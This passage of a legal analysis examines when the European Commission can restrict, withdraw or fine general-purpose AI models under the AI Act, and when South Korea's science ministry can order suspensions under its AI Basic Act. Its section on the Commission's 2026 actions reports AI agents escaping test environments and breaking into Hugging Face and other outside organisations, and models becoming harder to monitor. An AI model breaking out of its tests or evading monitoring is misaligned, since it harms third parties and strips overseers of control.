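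The Commission could answer that a request backed by a fine amounts to an order. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier described its powers that way in September 2026, when he told reporters that in "extreme cases", "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His remark is not a legal argument, but a court that treated requests under Article 93 as orders would find Article 5(3) much easier to accept.

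On balance the objectors have the better case. The mandate does not mention emergency measures, and the older laws show that lawmakers normally grant such a power expressly when they want the Commission to have it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reported that the Commission published the draft on 12 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April, so the Commission knew about the objection. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives draft wording almost identical to the final text. The Commission gave way on another point, raising the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. A committee of member-state representatives gave the regulation a favourable opinion, which suggests that governments were not troubled by Article 5(3), but their approval cannot make up for a missing legal basis.

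A provider could make these arguments in court by challenging the first order it received. The order would stay in effect until a court annulled or suspended it, because EU acts are presumed lawful. So even an order with a weak legal basis could hold up a launch for weeks. For a model already on the market, the Commission can avoid the dispute about Article 5(3) by sending an urgent request under Article 93 and hearing the provider afterwards.

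### Can a company break the Act before release?

The AI Act does not require approval before release, so launching a model without it is not in itself a breach. The Commission could block a launch under Article 5(3) only if an apparent breach had already happened.

The Act's definition of a provider makes it difficult for the Commission to block a model before release. A company becomes a provider of a model only when it places that model on the market. Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading by stating that the duties of model providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development work on models before they reach the market.

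A few duties nevertheless concern the time before release.

| Duty | When it applies | Can a company breach it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP (Article 52) | Within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of the company knowing that it will | Probably |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, for companies from outside it (Article 54) | Before placing the model on the EU market | No, the breach comes with the release |
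| Keep technical documentation (Article 53) | From the release, with updates | No |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks and protect it against theft (Article 55) | Throughout the model's life, on the Commission's reading | Disputed |

The duty to notify the Commission is the one most likely to apply before release. Developers plan the computing power for a training run in advance, so they know early that a model will pass the threshold, and the two-week deadline to notify can expire long before launch. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models advise companies to estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts. A company could argue that Article 52 applies only to providers and that it does not become one until it releases the model. But that reading would leave the words "it becomes known that it will be met" with almost no effect, and courts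 avoid such readings.

If a company were about to publish the weights of a very capable model without having notified the Commission, the missed notice could support an order under Article 5(3). The article requires urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, but it does not expressly require the infringement to have caused the risk. An order must also be proportionate, however, and the obvious remedy for a missed notice is for the company to submit it. A court might accept a ban of a few weeks because the company had deprived the Commission of time to examine the model, but it would be much less likely to accept an open-ended ban.

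A company that notified the Commission on time would be in a far stronger position, even if its model were just as dangerous. The notice does not start a waiting period, so an AI developer can launch its model the next day. EU law does impose a wait on large companies that want to merge, which need the Commission's clearance first.

Article 5(3) requires a finding of an infringement, and an expected breach does not meet that requirement. The Commission might still argue that a company about to launch a model without adequate safeguards is about to breach Article 55, and that waiting for the launch would be absurd. This argument has practical force when the model is open-weight and the release cannot be undone. Recital 114 of the Act also calls for providers to evaluate these models "in particular prior to" their first placing on the market.

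### Upgrades and staged launches

The July 2025 guidelines offer a way round this for some models. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and including the developer's later work on it, before or after release. If a company already sells a model in the EU and is training an improved version, both are the same model in the Commission's view, so the company is already the provider of the improved version and its duty to mitigate systemic risks covers that version before release.

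The Commission could then allege a breach before the new version came out. This would not work for a model from a fresh training run, which the guidelines treat as new, so the most capable new models would often not be covered. The guidelines are also only the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind courts.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines support that claim for upgrades of models already on the market, but it is doubtful for new models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-release research models. The Commission would probably need the developer's consent to test a new model before release.

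Developers often supply a new model to a few business customers before releasing it more widely, which can also help the Commission. If any of those first customers is in the EU, the model is on the EU market and the provider's duties apply in full. The Commission could then use Article 5(3) to stop the wider launch. It could not do so on this basis if the developer began with American customers only.

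### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of what the AI Office learns about a model before release comes through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out ways for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

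The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories write a framework that describes how they will assess and limit these risks. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model during development, and go ahead with the model only if the risks are acceptable. They also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks.

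The timing of that report limits its use for blocking a launch. A signatory must send it by the time it places the model on the market, but may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The AI Office may therefore receive the evidence on launch day. It could ask for documents earlier, but a company with a new model could object that the duty to supply them has not begun.

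Breaking a commitment in the Code could be evidence of an infringement of the Act after release, though it is not an infringement in itself. A company that released a model after its own tests showed an unacceptable risk would find it hard to claim that it had mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.

### Models that a company uses only internally

A developer may run a powerful model for months without selling it, and this can harm outsiders. Soares describes how an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had been running its agents in a cyber evaluation at the time.

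The AI Act deals with internal use mainly in its preamble, where recital 97 supports different conclusions. Under that recital, the duties do not apply to a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for a product or service the company supplies to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The sentence after that excludes models used before release, but only if research is the "sole purpose" of that use.

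The word "always" in the recital could mean that the exception for internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. A frontier developer that used an unreleased model to run customer support or check its security would then have to meet the Article 55 duties. This reading fits the order of the sentences, but the definition of a provider requires a release, and a recital cannot change a definition. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. That rule would cover a developer whose unreleased model answers European customers' requests.

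Using an unreleased model for research is better protected. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) points to a further exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It is less clear whether this covers a developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for, or design experiments on, its successor. Recital 97 covers a model used "for" research and development and does not limit this to research on the model itself, so a developer could claim the exemption while a dangerous model did a large share of its engineering work. The Commission could answer that such work is ordinary business and not the "sole purpose" of research, but the text does not clearly support that reading.

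Even if the Commission found a breach, an order under Article 5(3) would be a poor tool here, because preventing a model from being made available does nothing if the company has no plan to supply it. The word "including" allows other measures, so the Commission might order tighter security or a pause in certain uses. But it would then be using a disputed power to tell a company, often one based in the United States, how to run software on its own servers.

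## What happens if a provider refuses the Commission, and has the power been used?

A provider that refuses to withdraw its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to seize a model, block access to it or switch it off, so the pressure to comply comes almost entirely from the fine. By early December 2026 the Commission had demanded information from more than 30 companies but had not announced a request for measures, an interim order or a fine.

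### The four grounds for a fine

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- fails to answer a request for documents or information under Article 91, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
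- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

A provider that refuses to withdraw its model can be fined under the third ground. Intent is easy to prove because such refusals are rarely accidental. The provider's better defence is that the request was unlawful, for example because restricting the model would have been enough. A provider that withdraws its model can still be fined under the first ground if it broke the Act earlier.

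The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. Most fines would be lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

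A fine of $600 million may not outweigh the cost of leaving the European market. If the developer makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, or $5 billion a year, a withdrawal would cost it $600 million in sales after about 44 days. It would save the cost of serving those customers, so its lost profit would take longer to reach that amount. But a company that expected to be off the market for a year might find it cheaper to refuse and pay. The incentive to refuse is stronger for a fast-growing company, because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover. If sales had since doubled to $40 billion, the same fine would be 1.5% of current sales.

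The Commission could probably fine the company again if it still refused after the first decision. EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct, but continued refusal after a fine is arguably new conduct. The Commission would have to repeat the whole procedure.

### Disobeying an interim order

In 2026 the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures, but none of the four grounds mentions them. An interim order is not a measure requested under Article 93. The first ground covers infringements of "this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, whereas the power to order interim measures comes from a separate Commission regulation. The Commission could argue that disobeying an interim order also infringes the Act, but EU courts require a clear legal basis for penalties.

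It would be safer for the Commission to fine the provider for the infringement that led to the order, and to treat the disobedience as making that infringement more serious. But if the suspected infringement turns out not to have happened, the provider would face no penalty under the AI Act for ignoring a binding ban.

EU lawmakers did provide penalties for disobeying interim orders in competition law and in the two main laws on digital companies.

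| Law | Maximum fine for disobeying an interim order | Maximum daily penalty until the company obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | 10% of annual turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| Digital Markets Act | 10% of annual turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of annual turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| AI Act, for model providers | None specific to interim orders | None |

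Lawyers call a daily penalty a periodic penalty payment. Article 101 mentions it once, in a sentence on setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission's implementing regulation mentions it several times in its rules on time limits. Neither text authorises the Commission to impose one or sets a rate. The references look like leftovers from another law or an earlier draft, and the Commission almost certainly cannot impose daily penalties on model providers.

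Daily penalties would make a long refusal more expensive. At the 5% rate, the developer with a $20 billion turnover would owe about $2.7 million a day, and the total would exceed the $600 million maximum fine after 219 days. The AI Office can already impose daily penalties on companies whose AI systems it supervises, so it has more leverage in a case about a chatbot than in one about the model behind it.

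### How the Commission imposes a fine

The Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and considers the provider's reply before it decides on a fine. The implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

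The provider receives the documents from the Commission's file that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. It can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally see the rest of the documents unredacted but may not pass them on to the provider. Neither the provider nor these outsiders can see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. A provider could therefore face a fine in a case that began with an alert from the panel without learning how the panel's members debated it.

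In the invented water-treatment case from earlier, the Commission asked a provider to withdraw its model by 30 March 2027. If the provider refused and the Commission sent its findings on 1 April, the 21 days would run until 22 April. The Commission could not impose a fine before 23 April, and the model could stay on sale both before and after that date.

In practice the procedure would probably take much longer, because the Commission has no deadline to finish a case. In July 2026 it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had opened its first investigations of Google under that law in March 2024.

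The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or from the end of the conduct if it is continuous. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of a case restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. A provider is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by waiting, but such long limits don't push the Commission to act quickly against a dangerous model.

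### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They can annul an unlawful withdrawal order, but they cannot replace it with a milder measure.

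A provider would first have to show that it can challenge a withdrawal request. In a 1981 case brought by IBM, the Court of Justice held that companies can challenge only acts with binding legal effects. The provider would argue that a request is binding because refusing it can lead to a fine. If the court disagreed, the provider would have to refuse, wait for a fine and then argue that the request was unlawful. An interim order would avoid this problem because it takes the form of a decision.

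Going to court does not suspend a withdrawal. The provider must ask for a suspension separately, and the president of the General Court usually decides on it. The president grants a suspension only if all three of these conditions are met:

- The provider's case looks reasonably strong at first sight.
- The provider would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
- The provider's interest in a suspension outweighs the public interest in the measure.

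In an emergency, the president can suspend the measure for a short time before hearing the Commission.

Lost sales do not normally count as irreparable harm, because a company can in theory recover the money later. The provider would have to show that the withdrawal threatened its survival or would permanently damage its market position. A small developer that sells mainly in Europe might be able to show this, but a large American one probably could not.

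Amazon's challenge under the Digital Services Act is a useful comparison. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024, finding that the public interest in applying the law outweighed Amazon's interest. The public interest would weigh even more heavily if the Commission had solid evidence that a model could help attackers poison a water supply.

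A provider challenging an interim order would find the first condition easier to meet, because there are good arguments that the Commission had no authority to create the power to issue such orders. But the provider would still have to meet the other two.

### Providers outside the EU

The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that the rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Enforcing them abroad is harder. Under the EU treaties, national courts and bailiffs can enforce Commission decisions that impose a payment, but not those that order a company to stop supplying something.

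In an EU country, bailiffs could seize a fined provider's bank accounts or the money that European customers owe it. A provider with no European office and few business customers might have little to seize. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. For example, France's data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million in 2022, then demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order.

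Under Article 54, foreign providers must have an authorised representative in the EU, except providers of some open-source models without systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with it. It can also file serious incident reports on the provider's behalf, according to the European Commission's guidance for providers. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

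The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but few assets to seize. Article 101 allows fines only for providers, so the Commission cannot fine the representative for a provider's refusal. A representative's resignation could put pressure on the provider, which would have to find another representative or break the Act.

These weaknesses matter less for the largest developers, which have European subsidiaries and valuable contracts with European companies. They have reason to stay on good terms with the Commission even if it could never collect the full fine. A foreign company that releases a model's weights for free and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose.

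### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company acts as a representative for model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday.

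One set of requests covered safety and security, including testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The number of requests therefore doesn't show how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous models.

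The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but unlike simple requests about AI systems, they fall under Article 91, so providers have to answer them. EU digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The cases most relevant to a possible withdrawal involve AI agents that escaped from tests, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

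On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had sometimes learned of others from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

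That admission matters for the Commission's stronger powers. Incident reports are an obvious source of evidence to justify a withdrawal, and a provider cannot report an incident it does not know about.

Another obstacle is that the Act excludes pre-release research and testing. Constantin reports that lawyers say this puts the test incidents beyond the Act's reach. The argument is strongest for an unreleased model. If the model was already on sale, its provider had a continuing duty to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission could treat the escape as evidence of poor safeguards. So whether the Commission has a case could depend on which models were involved.

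The Commission is planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission had therefore not yet used its evaluation power against either company or asked either to restrict or withdraw a model. It had not announced a structured dialogue under the Act, although it said it was in close contact with both companies.

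Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but not necessarily towards a withdrawal. On a literal reading of the implementing regulation, the Commission could no longer make an interim order in a case once it had opened proceedings. It could still request a withdrawal under Article 93.

### The AI Office's resources

The AI Office can call on the 60 experts of its scientific panel and on a lead scientific adviser. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate has been appointed to the adviser role. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. These tests could help the Commission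 decide whether to open its own evaluation under Article 92.

The office is still working out how to test models inside the companies that develop them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to help it plan "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models. These evaluations could find problems that an outside user would miss, but they would require far more cooperation from the company.

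The AI Office also has an anonymous whistleblower channel for people who work with model providers, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build on a model. Its complaints tool for the public does not cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An outside researcher who found a dangerous ability in a model would have to contact the office or the scientific panel informally.

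### Is the Commission willing to act?

Critics doubt that the AI Office can judge the companies independently. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Under the Code of Practice, for instance, a company sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Commission could therefore find it hard to prove a breach if the company had followed its own framework.

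A group of nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, raised a similar concern in an open letter in November 2026. According to Uuk, they wrote that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They urged EU leaders to check those claims and follow up the information requests with the full range of powers, including fines and removing models from the market. The letter is evidence that the signatories were impatient, but not that the Commission was reluctant to use its powers, which it had held for less than four months.

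Politics may also hold the Commission back. The companies it is most likely to investigate are American, and President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could escalate those tensions. However, American pressure did not stop the Commission from fining Google in July 2026.

Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement, as they did under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. His prediction fits AI systems better than AI models, because the Commission can only request measures for models.

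The Commission has said publicly that it could recall a model in an extreme case, and its planned proceedings suggest it is ready to confront the largest developers. It is more likely to start with a fine for weak safeguards than with a withdrawal. To withdraw a model over the July incidents, it would have to show that taking the model away from European customers was a necessary response to failures in the developers' own test environments. Better containment would address that danger more directly.

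## When can South Korea's science ministry order a suspension?

South Korea's science ministry can issue a binding order to a frontier developer only after investigating and finding that the developer broke the AI Basic Act. A model's danger is not in itself a ground for an order. The order is directed at the breach, so it would take a model offline only if no milder measure would end the breach.

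### From suspicion to order

Article 40 gives the minister the power to issue orders. The Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of the Act's articles titles it "Fact-finding investigations" in English, and the Korean title adds a word meaning "and so on". Two of the article's paragraphs cover investigations, and the last sets out what the minister may order at the end of one.

Under Article 40(1), the ministry may investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when someone reports one. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, these duties are to label AI-generated output and to meet the safety requirements for the largest systems and the requirements for "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI is the law's term for systems in sensitive fields such as health care, energy and hiring. Other breaches are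 handled differently. For example, a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea faces a fine without any prior order.

It takes little to open an investigation, and companies objected to this. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in 2025 that many considered the clause one of the Act's most controversial, that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and that the government might add exceptions by decree. The low threshold would help the ministry investigate a dangerous frontier model. If a model had helped someone carry out an attack, for example, the ministry could easily suspect that its developer had not reduced the risks as the law requires. A warning that a model is dangerous would not be enough to open an investigation if nothing suggested a breach.

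The ministry can then demand data from the company and, under Article 40(2), send officials to its premises to examine records and other material. The officials follow Korea's general rules on administrative investigations, which normally require seven days' written notice unless a warning would let the company destroy evidence.

Article 40 is better suited to inspecting an office than to testing a model. It does not mention weights, source code or special access to a running system, all of which the Commission can demand under its 2026 implementing regulation. Korean officials could probably obtain the developer's own test results and incident logs as relevant data. A demand for the weights would rely on the same general wording, and a developer would have good reason to contest it. Park notes that BSA, the software industry group, asked the government in October 2025 to clarify how these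 powers would work. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which the ministry assigned to draft its safety guideline, has more expertise than ordinary inspectors, but it would probably need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased or restricted model.

If the investigation finds a violation, Article 40(3) lets the minister order the company to take the measures needed to stop or correct it. The minister must normally notify the company before issuing the order and give it at least 10 days to respond. An ordinary case would therefore take at least 17 days, plus the time for the inspection. For now, the grace period limits investigations to grave cases, which also rules out most orders.

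### Does an order suspend the violation or the service?

English summaries of the law differ on what the ministry can suspend. Cooley, an American law firm, writes without citing an article that the ministry "can order the suspension of a service if it poses a threat to safety". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* mentions suspension or corrective orders "where necessary". Park links both kinds of order to non-compliance, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes orders to halt "non-compliant practices".

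Article 40(3) supports the reading given by Park and the Future of Privacy Forum. The minister can issue an order only if there is a violation, and the order requires the company to stop that violation. Cooley describes a power to suspend the whole service over a threat to safety, but no article of the Act gives the minister that power.

If the ministry orders a company to stop running a video generator without the required labels, the company can add the labels and keep the generator open. If the ministry could suspend the service, it could force the company to close the generator even if the company could add the labels quickly.

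Sometimes, though, a company can end a violation only by pausing its service. For example, a frontier developer with no system for monitoring accidents might need three months to build one, and it would break the law every day until the system worked. The ministry could argue that the developer must stop offering the model in South Korea until then. In that case, Cooley's summary would be right about the result, but the legal ground would still be the missing system, and the suspension would have to end once the system was in place.

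The wording of Article 32, the safety duty for the largest systems, makes this argument harder than it first appears. Article 34 requires a company to take a list of safety measures "when providing" high-impact AI, in Park's translation. Providing the product without those measures is therefore the violation, and an order to stop the violation can naturally mean an order to stop providing the product. Article 32 has no such phrase. It requires companies to do certain safety work, so the violation is failing to do it. The ministry would reply that the duty runs "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", which includes the period when customers use the system, and that a company can't lawfully run the system without doing the work. That reply is reasonable, but it needs one more step than the argument under Article 34.

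General Korean administrative law also favours a narrow reading. An authority must choose the least restrictive measure that achieves its purpose, and it needs a basis in statute to restrict a company's rights. The Telecommunications Business Act, which the same ministry enforces, expressly allows the ministry to suspend a telecom company's business for up to a year, but the AI Basic Act contains no similar clause.

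How far an order could go therefore depends on the duty that the company breached.

| Breach | What would end it | Could the ministry stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated output without labels (Article 31) | Adding the labels | Perhaps, until the labels are in place |
| No real effort to assess and reduce risks (Article 32) | Doing that work | Arguably, if the risks are serious and the work takes time |
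| No system for monitoring and responding to accidents (Article 32) | Building the system | Arguably, on the same grounds |
| No report to the ministry (Article 32) | Filing the report | Very doubtful |
| No risk-management plan or human oversight for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Putting the measures in place | Yes, until they are in place |

Article 34 gives the ministry its clearest route to stopping a service, but it hardly touches the dangers particular to frontier models. It concerns high-impact AI, a category that depends on where people use the system. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the production of drinking water among the fields covered. A waterworks control system could therefore qualify, but a general chatbot that helps someone attack the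 waterworks does not, because nobody is using it to produce drinking water. According to Park, the ministry also reads the category narrowly and thinks few uses other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify.

### Which frontier models does the safety duty cover?

For a frontier model, the main ground for an order is a breach of the safety duty in Article 32. The ministry can enforce this duty by order because Article 40(3) applies to violations of the Act in general, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists the safety measures and the reporting of results among the duties that the ministry can investigate. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists corrective orders as a sanction for missing labels and for breaches of the high-impact rules, but names no sanction for breaches of Article 32.

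The Article 32 duty applies only to a system that meets all three conditions in Article 24 of the government's decree, which cover computing power, technology and risk. If a system fails any of them, there is no violation for the ministry to stop. In January 2026, the government's view was that no model met all three. If that still holds, the ministry cannot use Article 32 against any frontier model.

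The risk condition is likely to cause most of the disputes. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, and Shin & Kim mention only fundamental rights, while Park also lists life and physical safety. This difference probably matters little, since a threat to people's lives also threatens their most basic right. DLA Piper's version could matter more because it refers to the safety and rights "of users", and most victims of an attack on a water supply would never have used the model that helped the attacker. Park's version has no such limit and is the better guide because he follows the decree point by point.

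It is also unclear whether the ministry should measure a system's risk before or after the developer adds safeguards. A developer could argue that its filters make the system safe enough to fall outside Article 32. If that argument succeeded, the developer would no longer have any legal duty to maintain the filters. For that reason, the ministry should assess what the system could do without its safeguards, and a court would probably agree.

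Nobody has to settle these questions before a model reaches the market. For high-impact AI, Article 33 lets a company ask the minister to confirm whether its product qualifies. Article 32 has no such procedure, so the developer decides for itself whether the three conditions hold, and the ministry might not challenge that decision until it investigates. The developer could then contest any resulting order by arguing that the ministry had misjudged the system's risk.

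The ministry's rules place the Article 32 duty on companies that develop AI, according to Park's comparison of the EU and Korean laws. A Korean company that only resells access to a foreign model would not breach the article if the foreign developer ignored it. The ministry would have to direct its order at the developer.

### What must a frontier developer do?

Article 32 requires the companies it covers to mitigate risks, set up a system to respond to accidents, and submit the results of this work to the minister. It sets no date for the submission, so the ministry's notice on the details, still a draft in August 2026, will largely determine whether the ministry learns about a dangerous ability before customers do.

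According to Park, lawmakers drew partly on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down completely in place before they began training it. Article 32 contains no such requirement, so a Korean suspension order would depend on whatever controls the developer had chosen to build.

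### A developer that reports nothing

Suppose a developer offers Korean customers a hosted model that meets all three conditions but sends the ministry no results. This is a clear breach, and the ministry doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. It can investigate, confirm that the results are missing and order the developer to submit them by a set date.

The ministry would struggle to justify suspending the service only because the developer failed to send a document. The developer can end the breach by sending it, so a suspension would go much further than necessary. If the developer had done thorough safety work and merely failed to report it, a suspension would also do nothing for safety.

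The ministry can do more if it suspects that the developer has no risk assessment results to report. A developer that refuses to show any risk assessment gives the ministry reason to believe that it never made one, which would be a separate and more serious breach. The ministry would have to investigate that breach and could then order the developer to do the missing assessment. If the model had already contributed to an accident, the ministry could reasonably require the developer to suspend access until the assessment was done. This is probably the ministry's best chance of taking a frontier model offline, and it depends on the developer having been careless or uncooperative.

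A developer could avoid most of this by submitting a report with little detail, because Article 32 requires it to submit results but does not say how detailed they must be. Until the notice specifies that, the ministry would have to show that the underlying work was inadequate, which takes far more expertise than noticing that a report is missing.

### A developer that does everything required

Suppose another developer finds that its model can guide amateurs through an attack on a water treatment plant, giving a usable plan in 60 of 100 test attempts. The developer adds filters that cut this to five in 100, monitors for misuse and reports all of this to the ministry. An attacker who can keep trying will still get a plan. Has the developer mitigated the risk?

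In ordinary language, a developer that has reduced a risk without removing it has mitigated that risk. The duty to set up a system for responding to accidents supports this reading, because lawmakers would not have required one if they had expected companies to remove every risk. The Act also sets no level of risk that a company may not exceed. Korean courts interpret the legal basis for burdensome orders strictly and do not extend it to the company's disadvantage, so the developer would have a strong defence.

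The ministry's best counter-argument is that Article 32 opens by requiring companies to do this work "to ensure the safety" of the system. A measure that leaves the public in serious danger would not fulfil that duty, however much it improves test results. The ministry could add that the developer can always reduce the risk further by withdrawing the model. But that would turn a duty to reduce risks into a duty to withdraw any model whose remaining risk the ministry considered too high. Lawmakers who wanted such a rule would have had to specify how much risk is too much.

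A court would most likely take a middle position and ask whether the developer had done what a competent developer could reasonably do. If other companies' filters brought the same risk down to one in 1,000, a developer that stopped at five in 100 would probably be in breach. So would a developer that ignored a new danger after release, because its duty continues for as long as the system is in use. The ministry could not issue an order against a developer that had done everything feasible, even if its model was still dangerous, because there would be no violation to stop or correct.

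The ministry could use its notice to strengthen the duty to "mitigate" risks. Article 32(3) requires the minister to determine how companies must carry out their safety work, whereas Article 34 only lets the minister "recommend" that companies follow the detailed measures for high-impact AI. The notice on frontier systems therefore looks binding, and the minister could use it to specify the tests a system must pass or the safeguards it must have. A ban on running systems above a certain level of risk would be more doubtful, because Article 32(3) authorises the minister to set methods for carrying out existing duties, and a developer could object that a ban is a new duty. The Commission faces a similar objection to its power to order interim measures.

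The Korean minister can issue an order only after a breach. The Commission can arguably act against a dangerous model without alleging one, but under Article 93 it can only make a request.

### Emergencies, recalls and new releases

The AI Basic Act has no emergency procedure. None of the article headings listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT refers to one, and Article 40(3) allows an order only after an investigation has established a violation. South Korea's general law on administrative procedure lets an authority skip the usual notice and comment period if public safety requires urgent action. That exception could speed up an order the minister already has the power to issue, but it does not allow the minister to act on suspicion alone.

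The ministry could still move quickly in a clear case, because Article 40 sets no minimum length for an investigation. If a developer's own report showed a grave risk and no attempt to reduce it, officials could confirm the breach from the documents and the minister could issue an order within days. An ambiguous case would take longer, and the model would stay available in the meantime.

The Act has no recall power either. A measure that "corrects" a violation could perhaps include taking a model back from business customers, but the ministry would have to show that the violation continued for as long as those customers had the model. South Korea's privacy regulator has interrupted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek, but it did so under data-protection law.

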